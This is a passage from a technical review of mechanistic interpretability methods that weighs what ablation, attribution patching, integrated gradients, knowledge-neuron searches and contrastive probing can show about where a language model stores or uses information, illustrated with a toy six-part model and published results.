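a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with the component set to a and the original output

They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss. Even if the replacement is chosen at random, its expected loss is an average over the possible constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Any additional loss under zeroing, averaging or resampling must therefore come from spoofing.

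For R, with squared error as the loss, zeroing gives an error of 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, or 0.5 on average. The best constant is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on both kinds of prompt. For N, the best constant is 1, which gives an error of 0.

Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under averaging. So on this task, most of what the usual methods measured was damage from the replacement. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, they also corrupted the subject with a fitted constant instead of noise. The peak effect of five attention layers at the last token rose from 20.2% to 42.6% of the lost probability, while the effect of layers that seemed unimportant fell from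 7.0% to 1.7%, making the important layers easier to distinguish.

N scores 0 because a fitted constant keeps everything the task's prompts have in common. That score is right for finding which parts distinguish one prompt from another, but wrong for finding which parts must work for the model to answer at all. Optimal ablation doesn't help with duplicates either, because setting A to 0 leaves every output unchanged as long as B is intact.

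### Later components make up for the loss

Trained models rarely contain exact copies like A and B, but they still compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's score, with every later layer held fixed. The total effect is how much the score drops when the researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers recompute. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablation might also disrupt the later layers.

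McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, drawing replacement values from 15 other prompts each time. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer and now did so less. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the general explanation.

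Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in many models, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

When a model partly compensates for a removed attention head, some of the compensation comes from normalisation rather than from another component taking over the head's function. Just before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

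They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the head looks less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. On their account nothing switches on after an ablation. Some components oppose the signal all the time, and an ablation merely relieves them of their work. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false, by moving the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict to several points on their scale and measuring what later components then contributed. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution fitted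 a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component that became active only when the signal failed would give a bent line instead. Of the 68 components, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they worked against the signal, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. The evidence is good for this task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The lines also hold only within the range of normal activations.

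Cancellation is common in undisturbed models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. But GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, was one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't account for those heads.

The backup heads look more like real substitutes. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

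Gong and colleagues also prove that no score measured on components one by one in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, first with the main heads present and then with them removed, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. In the six-part model, zeroing A has an effect of 0 while B is present and 1 once B is gone, whereas zeroing D has an effect of 0 both times. On GPT-2 small, the method ranked the known backups above other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. However, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones in order to remove them.

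Compensation also seems to weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated name-retrieving heads in six Pythia models and compared the models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, leaving the output about 0.05 logits above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. One reason is that the smaller model has heads that strongly suppress the leading name, and they suppress it less when it loses support. These results concern one task, but they suggest that ablation understates a component's contribution most in the small models whose circuits researchers have mapped in most detail.

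Rushing and Nanda offer a partial defence of ablation. Researchers studying a circuit only have to identify which components belong to it, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so moderately underestimating a component's effect seldom changes the list. This defence works when repair is partial, but it fails for the name-supplying heads of GPT-2 small, where removing all three at once reduced the model's preference by about a tenth. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle on ordinary prompts.

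### One weight that all text depends on

The opposite error is to credit a component with a behaviour because removing it breaks the model. In an extreme case, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Mengxia Yu and colleagues, 2024) identifies single weights whose removal ruins a language model. Setting one such weight in Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by three orders of magnitude, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other large weights did little harm by comparison.

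Someone who studied only landmark recall would find that this weight is necessary for recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but it is equally necessary for everything else the model does. N has the same role in the six-part model, where zeroing it does as much damage as zeroing R.

Testing the ablation on unrelated tasks reveals the mistake. Suppose the six-part model also answers questions about the Louvre, through a second relay Q but the same N. Zeroing N stops both answers, while zeroing R stops only "Seattle". A random-site control, which applies the same ablation to randomly chosen components, would not reveal the mistake. Removing random weights does almost nothing, so the critical weight would stand out even more.

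Even a selective loss can mislead if one task is harder than the other, because mild general damage will show up in the harder task first. Neuropsychologists guard against this by looking for a double dissociation, in which two lesions have opposite effects, because a difference in difficulty can't produce both results. Here, zeroing R must stop the answer about the Space Needle and spare the one about the Louvre, and zeroing Q must do the reverse.

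### The Donkey Kong transistor

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a system that people already understand completely. For their paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games still started. Roughly 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many were not necessary for any of them.

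Deleting any one of the remaining transistors stopped some games but not others. A few hundred single deletions gave the kind of selective result that researchers look for in a lesion study, with some stopping only Donkey Kong and others only Space Invaders. By the usual reasoning, an investigator would conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor.

The chip's transistors carry out small general operations, such as one step in adding two numbers, and none is dedicated to a particular game. Deleting a transistor stops only one game if that game happens to rely on an operation the others can do without. The deletions correctly showed that the game cannot run without that transistor, but it is a mistake to conclude that the transistor is for that game.

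The microprocessor example passes the tests recommended above, since the deletions spare unrelated games and together form a double dissociation. Those controls rule out general damage, but they don't show what a component computes. An attention head might likewise perform a general operation, such as copying an earlier word, that only one of the tested tasks needs. Testing on more tasks makes researchers less likely to mistake such a head for one specific to that task, but they still could.

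### Matched control sets

A further control is to remove components similar to the selected ones and test whether the effect is the same. Gong and colleagues used it to check that their method responded to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that came closest to the real name-supplying heads in depth, in harm to the task and in disturbance to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, and the ranking score fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, which is no better than chance.

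In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) matched their controls on what the heads do in the undisturbed model. They studied a brief period early in training when Pythia models, given a sentence about Mary and John, prefer the name that appears twice over the correct one. Using separate prompts, they selected heads whose replacement helped the correct answer. With that selection fixed, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with averages from prompts in which no name repeats.

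They built 200 control sets of the same size from heads in the same layers. The control heads resembled the selected ones in their attention to each name, the size of their outputs, how strongly they wrote the repeated name, and how far they distinguished one name from another. The table shows how much each replacement strengthened the correct name, first relative to the repeated name alone, then relative to the stronger of the repeated name and a third name absent from the prompt.

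| Model | Correct name compared with | Selected heads | Range of 200 control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Pythia 160M | Repeated name | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 |
| Official Pythia 160M | Stronger of two others | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 |
| Separately trained 160M | Repeated name | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 |
| Separately trained 160M | Stronger of two others | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 |

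In the official model, no control set comes close to the selected heads. In the separately trained model, the selected heads do barely better than the best control set on one measure and worse on the other, so the case for these particular heads is much weaker there.

Even an intervention that improves the answer needs this control, because at this stage of training random disruption can improve it too. When Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the model's state at the second mention of the repeated name with a random vector of the same size, the preference for the correct name improved by 0.920, almost as much as the 0.953 they got from a carefully matched prompt. Almost any disruption at that position helped, so only the comparison with other heads shows that the choice of heads mattered.

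The comparison favours the selected heads in one respect, because Dahiya and Blondin chose them for the benefit of replacing them and chose the controls only for their resemblance to them. The result shows that the benefit carries over to new prompts and that the matched features do not explain it, but it does not show what the heads compute. To test that, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name there. In the official model, the original name's score fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.257. The heads were therefore copying whichever name they read, which removing them could not have established. Later in training, replacing the same heads no longer gave a consistent benefit, so even a well-controlled ablation describes a component's role only at the point in training when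 it was done.

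## Gradient attribution and what sensitivity shows

Causal tracing and ablation need a separate run of the model for every component they test. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, reads a 1,024-token prompt. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all the components together, using derivatives, the rates at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly.

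### Estimating a patch from a slope

Hold everything else in a run fixed and treat the output F as a function of one activation, a. Patching replaces the clean value a with the corrupted value a′, so its true effect is F(a′) − F(a). If the graph of F were a straight line between the two values, the slope at a would be enough to work this out:

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × F′(a)

When the activation is a vector, the researcher multiplies each coordinate's change by its derivative and adds up the products. Nanda introduced this estimate in *Attribution Patching*. Its name is easily confused with activation patching, the experiment it approximates. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, so the whole calculation takes only that pass, one clean run and one corrupted run. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of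 a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

A slope from the clean run estimates the effect of removing a clean value, while a slope from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring one.

In the six-part model, A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt, so A + B = 2 and R = min(1, 2) = 1. A small change to A leaves the sum above 1 and R unchanged, so the slope at A is zero. The output is R × N + E, and R and N are both 1, so the slope is 1 at R, N and E. The table multiplies each slope by the clean value minus the corrupted one, so a positive score means that the part supports the answer.

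| Part | Slope on clean prompt | Slope × difference, clean prompt | Slope × difference, corrupted prompt | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw slope does not distinguish R, N and E, although E contributes nothing on any prompt. Multiplying the slope by the difference between the prompts removes N and E, because neither changes. This leaves only R on the clean prompt, as resampling one part at a time did, and A, B and R on the corrupted prompt, as causal tracing did. The estimates are exact here, so they miss A and B on the clean prompt because duplicates are tested one at a time, not because the gradient is inaccurate.

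### Integrated gradients

A slope at one end of the path can miss a change that happens further along. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope over the whole straight path from a baseline input to the real one:

score = (value − baseline value) × average slope along the path

Suppose the signal s rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that A and B rise together. R follows their sum until s reaches ½ and then stays at 1. The slope at A is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and A scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. B scores the same. Together they account for the full change of 1 in the output, a property called completeness. (R scores 1 as well, because it carries the same signal further along, so the scores add up properly only for parts that sit side by side.)

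Integrated gradients thus find both stores and ignore D, which neither single-part ablation nor the clean slope did. A and B each score 0.5, even though each holds the whole fact. They would also score 0.5 each if R were their average, but removing one would then halve the output. The score is therefore the same whether two parts duplicate each other or each supply half of the output.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients are the only method in a certain class that satisfies particular sets of requirements. One set includes completeness and a rule that an input that doesn't affect the function's output must score zero. The paper repairs earlier uniqueness claims, for which others had found counterexamples. These theorems support using the method to divide up a change in output. They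 don't concern where a network stores anything, and R still gets the highest score even though it stores nothing.

### Scoring connections

Researchers who want to find a circuit also need to know which connections between components matter, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them at the level of heads and MLPs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extends the estimate to connections. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores a connection from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the slope of the model's output with respect to v's input, then keeps the connections with the largest scores. The paper compares this method with ACDC, a slower one that patches connections and prunes those with little effect. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching came closer to the circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand.

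Surprisingly, the approximation outperformed a method that uses real patching, but not because its estimates were accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Syed and colleagues note that the hand-mapped circuits are imperfect. A method can therefore match those circuits more closely without estimating patching effects more accurately.

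Gradient attribution also fails with some output measures. Researchers often use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this by combining the method with integrated gradients. They run the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings and average the slopes. Five blends were enough in their experiments, although they give only a rough average. In the six-part model, with s at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two blends have a slope at A, so A scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the plain version found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. It had underrated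 the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs. The averaged version found that connection.

### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate of zero for A was correct, because patching A has no effect. Attribution patching gives a false zero if we treat the sum S = A + B as one component, with a value of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching S lowers the output from 1 to 0, but attribution patching predicts no change because the slope at S = 2 is zero. The slope is zero there because R stays at 1 until S falls below 1. This error is due to saturation, which means that the function is flat where the researcher measures the slope but steep elsewhere.

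Attention heads saturate easily. A head turns a matching score for each earlier token into a share of its attention, and the function it uses flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a token's score relative to the others is 6 in the clean run, which gives it 99.8% of the attention, and −2 after patching, which gives it 11.9%. The true drop is about 0.88, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

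Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each patch and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads and positions takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also be far off when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly adds 10 to the answer's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 9, so the total effect is 1. If the gradients overstate the later response by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

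To detect such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, repeat the estimate for each, and average the absolute values with a small adjustment for the layer that contains the component. In a ten-layer version of the example, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that responds gives 10, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.1. The adjusted average is (10 + 8 × 0.1)/9 = 1.2. It is close to 1 only by luck, but the method no longer misses the component.

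AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, combines the two repairs. In Pythia-12B, cancellation plausibly explains two of the three worst misses among neurons that the blocking step corrected. Those two neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect.

### How closely the estimates follow real patching

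Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how many runs it takes to find the components with the largest real effects when a researcher checks components in order of estimated effect. In Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching did better than the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* did better still. The estimates were only somewhat less useful on a pair of unrelated passages of text. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. These tests measure how well the methods rank components, not how close the estimated effects are to the real ones.

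Nanda had also compared the sizes on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and for whole residual-stream states, where a patch changes a large part of the input to later layers.

In June 2026 Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also derived a correction from the next term in the approximation, which depends on how much the slope itself is changing:

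correction = ½ × (a′ − a)² × F″(a)

A more careful version splits the patch into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
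| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

For name completion, five steps remove most of the error in two of the three models. For factual recall, which most of this literature studies, the error starts above 50% and hardly falls. Differences in the prompts can't fully explain this gap. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the first task and inserted a random token in the second, but they also used random tokens in a task about comparing years, where five steps brought Llama's error down to 6.5%. Integrated gradients with ten steps did no better on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, with an error of 40.6%. With enough steps along each head's own path, integrated gradients would have to converge on the true effect, so either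 the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path or the comparison has some other source of error.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only the nearest nonlinear step, as AtP\* does for attention, therefore leaves much of the error. A single-step correction also misses the drop for S in the six-part model, because the second derivative at S = 2 is zero too. Only a method that takes measurements further along the path can detect it.

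A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can be a warning that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2 small, this check flagged a head that ranked 7th by its real effect on name completion but only 27th by its gradient score.

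### Ease of change and storage

A raw gradient measures how fast the output changes when someone nudges a component. Convenience is the sense of location closest to what this measures. Someone could make the six-part model answer "Seattle" more often by pushing on E, which has a gradient as high as any other component's even though the model never uses it. A and B store the fact but have gradients of zero.

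Looking at weights instead of activations doesn't help. Suppose A = w × s, where w is the weight that stores the fact and equals 1. The slope at w is zero on the clean prompt because B keeps R saturated, and zero on the corrupted prompt because s = 0. A method that used gradients on either prompt to choose which weights to edit or unlearn would miss w.

Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients to find places to steer a model. They propose looking for features in a sparse autoencoder that would have a large effect *if activated*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. E is useful to find for steering.

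Even as a measure of editability, a gradient is accurate only for small changes. Setting A and B to 0 together removes the fact completely, even though the gradient for each is zero.

This argument applies much less to attribution patching, since multiplying by the difference between runs excludes a part like E. In favourable cases, its scores also agree well with interventions. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on the name-completion task, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest real effects in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between real patching and their averaged scores for connections on all six of their tasks. Where the agreement is that close, a gradient score is nearly as good as the experiment it replaces, and it is graded a level below patching mostly because the agreement may not have been checked. But attribution patching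 can't show where a fact is stored, because the patching it approximates doesn't show that.

Nanda points out a case where attribution patching may be more informative than real patching, even though its estimate of the effect is wrong. When backup heads compensate fully for a patched head, real patching shows no effect. Attribution patching may still flag the head because it uses the gradient at the starting point, which the nonlinear compensation usually doesn't cancel in the same way.

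### Knowledge neurons

The boldest claim about storage based on gradients comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP neuron they computed

score = w × average slope of p(answer) as the neuron's activation goes from 0 to w

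where w is the activation on the real prompt. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score, and then only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact out of 36,864, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and facts about different relations shared 0.09.

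Adding up a slope over a path gives the total change along it. If only one neuron moves, the score therefore equals p(answer) with the neuron intact minus p(answer) with the neuron set to zero. As written, the formula is zero ablation of a single neuron, so it misses duplicates such as A and B and credits N as much as R. (Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact, far too fast for the 6.6 million separate gradients that moving each neuron alone would take. Their program presumably moves many neurons together, in which case duplicates would share the credit, as they do under integrated gradients.)

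Setting the knowledge neurons of a fact to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2% either way. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the vectors that the knowledge neurons write and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4% of cases, but in none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

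These results show that the neurons influence the answer, and that the influence is fairly specific to the fact. The edit is weaker evidence that the neurons store the fact. It writes the new answer into the output of neurons that fire on the prompt and are close to the end of the model, and it might work on any such neurons. Random neurons are a weak control because they may barely fire on the prompt. The highly active neurons would have been a fairer control, but Dai and colleagues don't report editing them.

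### Facts or word patterns

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones. The plural neuron turned up for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that". By the usual measures, grammatical number was as sharply localized as facts are, and in the same top layers.

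Niu and colleagues then set each neuron to zero. Without the plural neuron, plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" became less likely, and most singular ones became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely. It usually comes before plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural, since English allows "scattered rioting". They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

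The shifts in probability seldom changed the model's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main test and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They also examined the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which rewrites MLP weights. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited the model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. They argue from this that MLPs hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

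The grammar result is the most damaging part of the critique. The method finds "knowledge neurons" for the choice between "that" and "those", so it is picking out neurons that shift the balance between candidate words, whatever the reason for the choice. The low rate of changed answers is less decisive, because a model may keep several copies of a fact, like A and B, or follow several cues to a plural. The test with Rome is also strict. Weights could store a link from Canada to Ottawa that works in only one direction. That would be storage in the sense that matters for localization, even if it arguably isn't knowledge.

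Researchers still use the term "knowledge neurons" despite the critique. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for them in models that handle both images and text. One of its main tests is whether suppressing the neurons removes the target knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. A relay that serves only one fact, such as R, would also pass that test.

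## Contrastive selection and what a difference in activity shows

Contrastive selection compares a model's activity on two sets of examples, one with the behaviour and one without it, and changes nothing inside the model. One forward pass per example measures the activity of every component, so the method needs little compute even for very large models. But a difference in activity doesn't show that the output depends on that difference.

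### Three ways to score a difference

The simplest score is the difference between a unit's average activation on the two sets. This favours units with large activations, because a unit that usually sits near 100 can easily shift by 2, while a unit that stays between 0 and 1 cannot. A statistical test such as Welch's t-test corrects for this by dividing the difference by the unit's variability:

t = (mean with − mean without) / √(variance with / number with + variance without / number without)

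Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged, because the difference and the variability grow by the same factor.

The third option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a component's activations which set an example came from. The component's score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. Probes suit attention heads, whose output is a vector, because a probe can combine many numbers that each differ only slightly between sets.

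All three scores depend on how well the researcher matches the two sets. If the truthful answers in a dataset are longer than the false ones, each method will also select components that track length. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reduces this risk by comparing grammatical sentences with corresponding ungrammatical ones. It takes the absolute value of each activation, applies Welch's t-test and keeps the top 1% of units.

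### The unread copy in the six-part model

The table shows contrastive selection applied to the six-part model. The last column shows what happens when a researcher adds 1 to each part on the corrupted prompt, where the output is normally 0.

| Part | Mean difference | Best probe accuracy | Corrupted output after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| R | 1 | 100% | 1 |
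| N | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| D | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| E | 0 | 50% | 1 |

Contrastive selection finds both stores, which ablating one part at a time missed. It also selects D, which no other part reads, and can't distinguish D from A, B or R. It rejects E, even though a researcher could easily change the answer through E.

With a little noise, D can even rank above A. Suppose a researcher uses 100 prompts of each kind, and random variation gives A a standard deviation of 0.5 and D one of 0.1. Then t is 1 / (0.5 × √(2/100)) = 14.1 for A and 1 / (0.1 × √(2/100)) = 70.7 for D. The test ranks D higher because its copy of the signal is less noisy, even though D has no effect on the output.

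### Information that a model holds but does not use

A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself. For example, a probe for nouns could memorise which words are nouns, even if the model does not represent that category. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents.

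Passing this control shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing the direction that a probe relies on from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changed. This method ablates a direction, and it would give D a score of zero.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a case that closely resembles D. The models process sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([])", so a researcher can calculate the exact nesting depth at each position. Probes could read this depth and a measure of distance from the activations early in training, and could also do so on sequences unlike those in the training data. Yet removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. This is possible partly because a model can close a bracket correctly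 if it knows the type of the most recent unclosed one, whatever the depth. The same pattern appeared in simple English sentences built from templates.

Probes can also miss components that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process regions of an image as tokens, on a counting task. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count from them. These tokens may hold intermediate results that later layers turn into a count, and a probe trained to predict the count would not detect those results. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

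*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tried to use a probe's weights to find which parts of an activation matter for truthfulness. It split a true/false probe into sparse autoencoder features and ablated different sets of them, excluding interventions that made the model incoherent. Choosing features by how strongly they activate, as well as by their relation to the probe, flipped the model's behaviour in only 17.6% of cases, though this was nearly three times the rate for the features whose directions were closest to the probe's. The difference may be partly because a feature can point in the same direction as the probe but seldom activate.

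### Steering a model towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) combines contrastive selection with an edit, so it seems to supply the missing causal evidence. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
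2. Train a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and select the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. As the model writes its own answers, push each selected head's output in the direction that separates true from false.

The push in the third step is

new head output = old head output + α × σ × u

where u is the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. This direction worked better than the one given by the probe's own weights.

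The best single probe was 83.3% accurate. The original experiments edited 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. On Alpaca, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Editing every head did no better than editing the selected ones, which made the selected heads seem special. The paper did not claim to understand the mechanism, but readers could easily take the result to show that the model represents truth in a small set of heads.

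Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that reading in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They replicated the method on Alpaca-7B with 16 selected heads, and then with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They multiplied the scores for truthfulness and informativeness, because a model can avoid saying anything false by declining to answer. The selected heads did far better than the random ones on this measure (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

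This random-site control is unfair to the random heads, because the researcher uses the same activations to choose the heads and to design the push. A head whose activity barely differs between true and false answers will have a low probe accuracy, and its estimated direction will be mostly noise. E is an extreme case. Its mean difference is 0, so the recipe would add nothing to it, and the researcher would conclude that editing E has no effect, although adding 1 to it restores the answer completely.

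### The best possible edit at each site

Wang and Veitch therefore compared sites by the best edit they could find for each one. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, with an objective called IPO (identity preference optimisation), which was developed for training whole models on people's preferences. For each pair, let

gain = log[p(true answer) / p₀(true answer)] − log[p(false answer) / p₀(false answer)]

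where p is the edited model's probability and p₀ the original model's. Training minimises the average of

(gain − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the smallest value used, the target gain is 5, so the edit should multiply the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's by e⁵ ≈ 148. Fixing a target makes the edit less likely to push the probabilities further than necessary and damage the answers in other ways.

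Next, they restricted the edit to chosen heads. Let o be the combined output of all 32 heads in a layer and W the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream. The edit adds

(a · o) × W b

to the residual stream. The vector b gives the direction of the push and is zero except at the chosen heads. The vector a sets its strength, which can vary with the prompt, whereas the original method always pushes equally hard.

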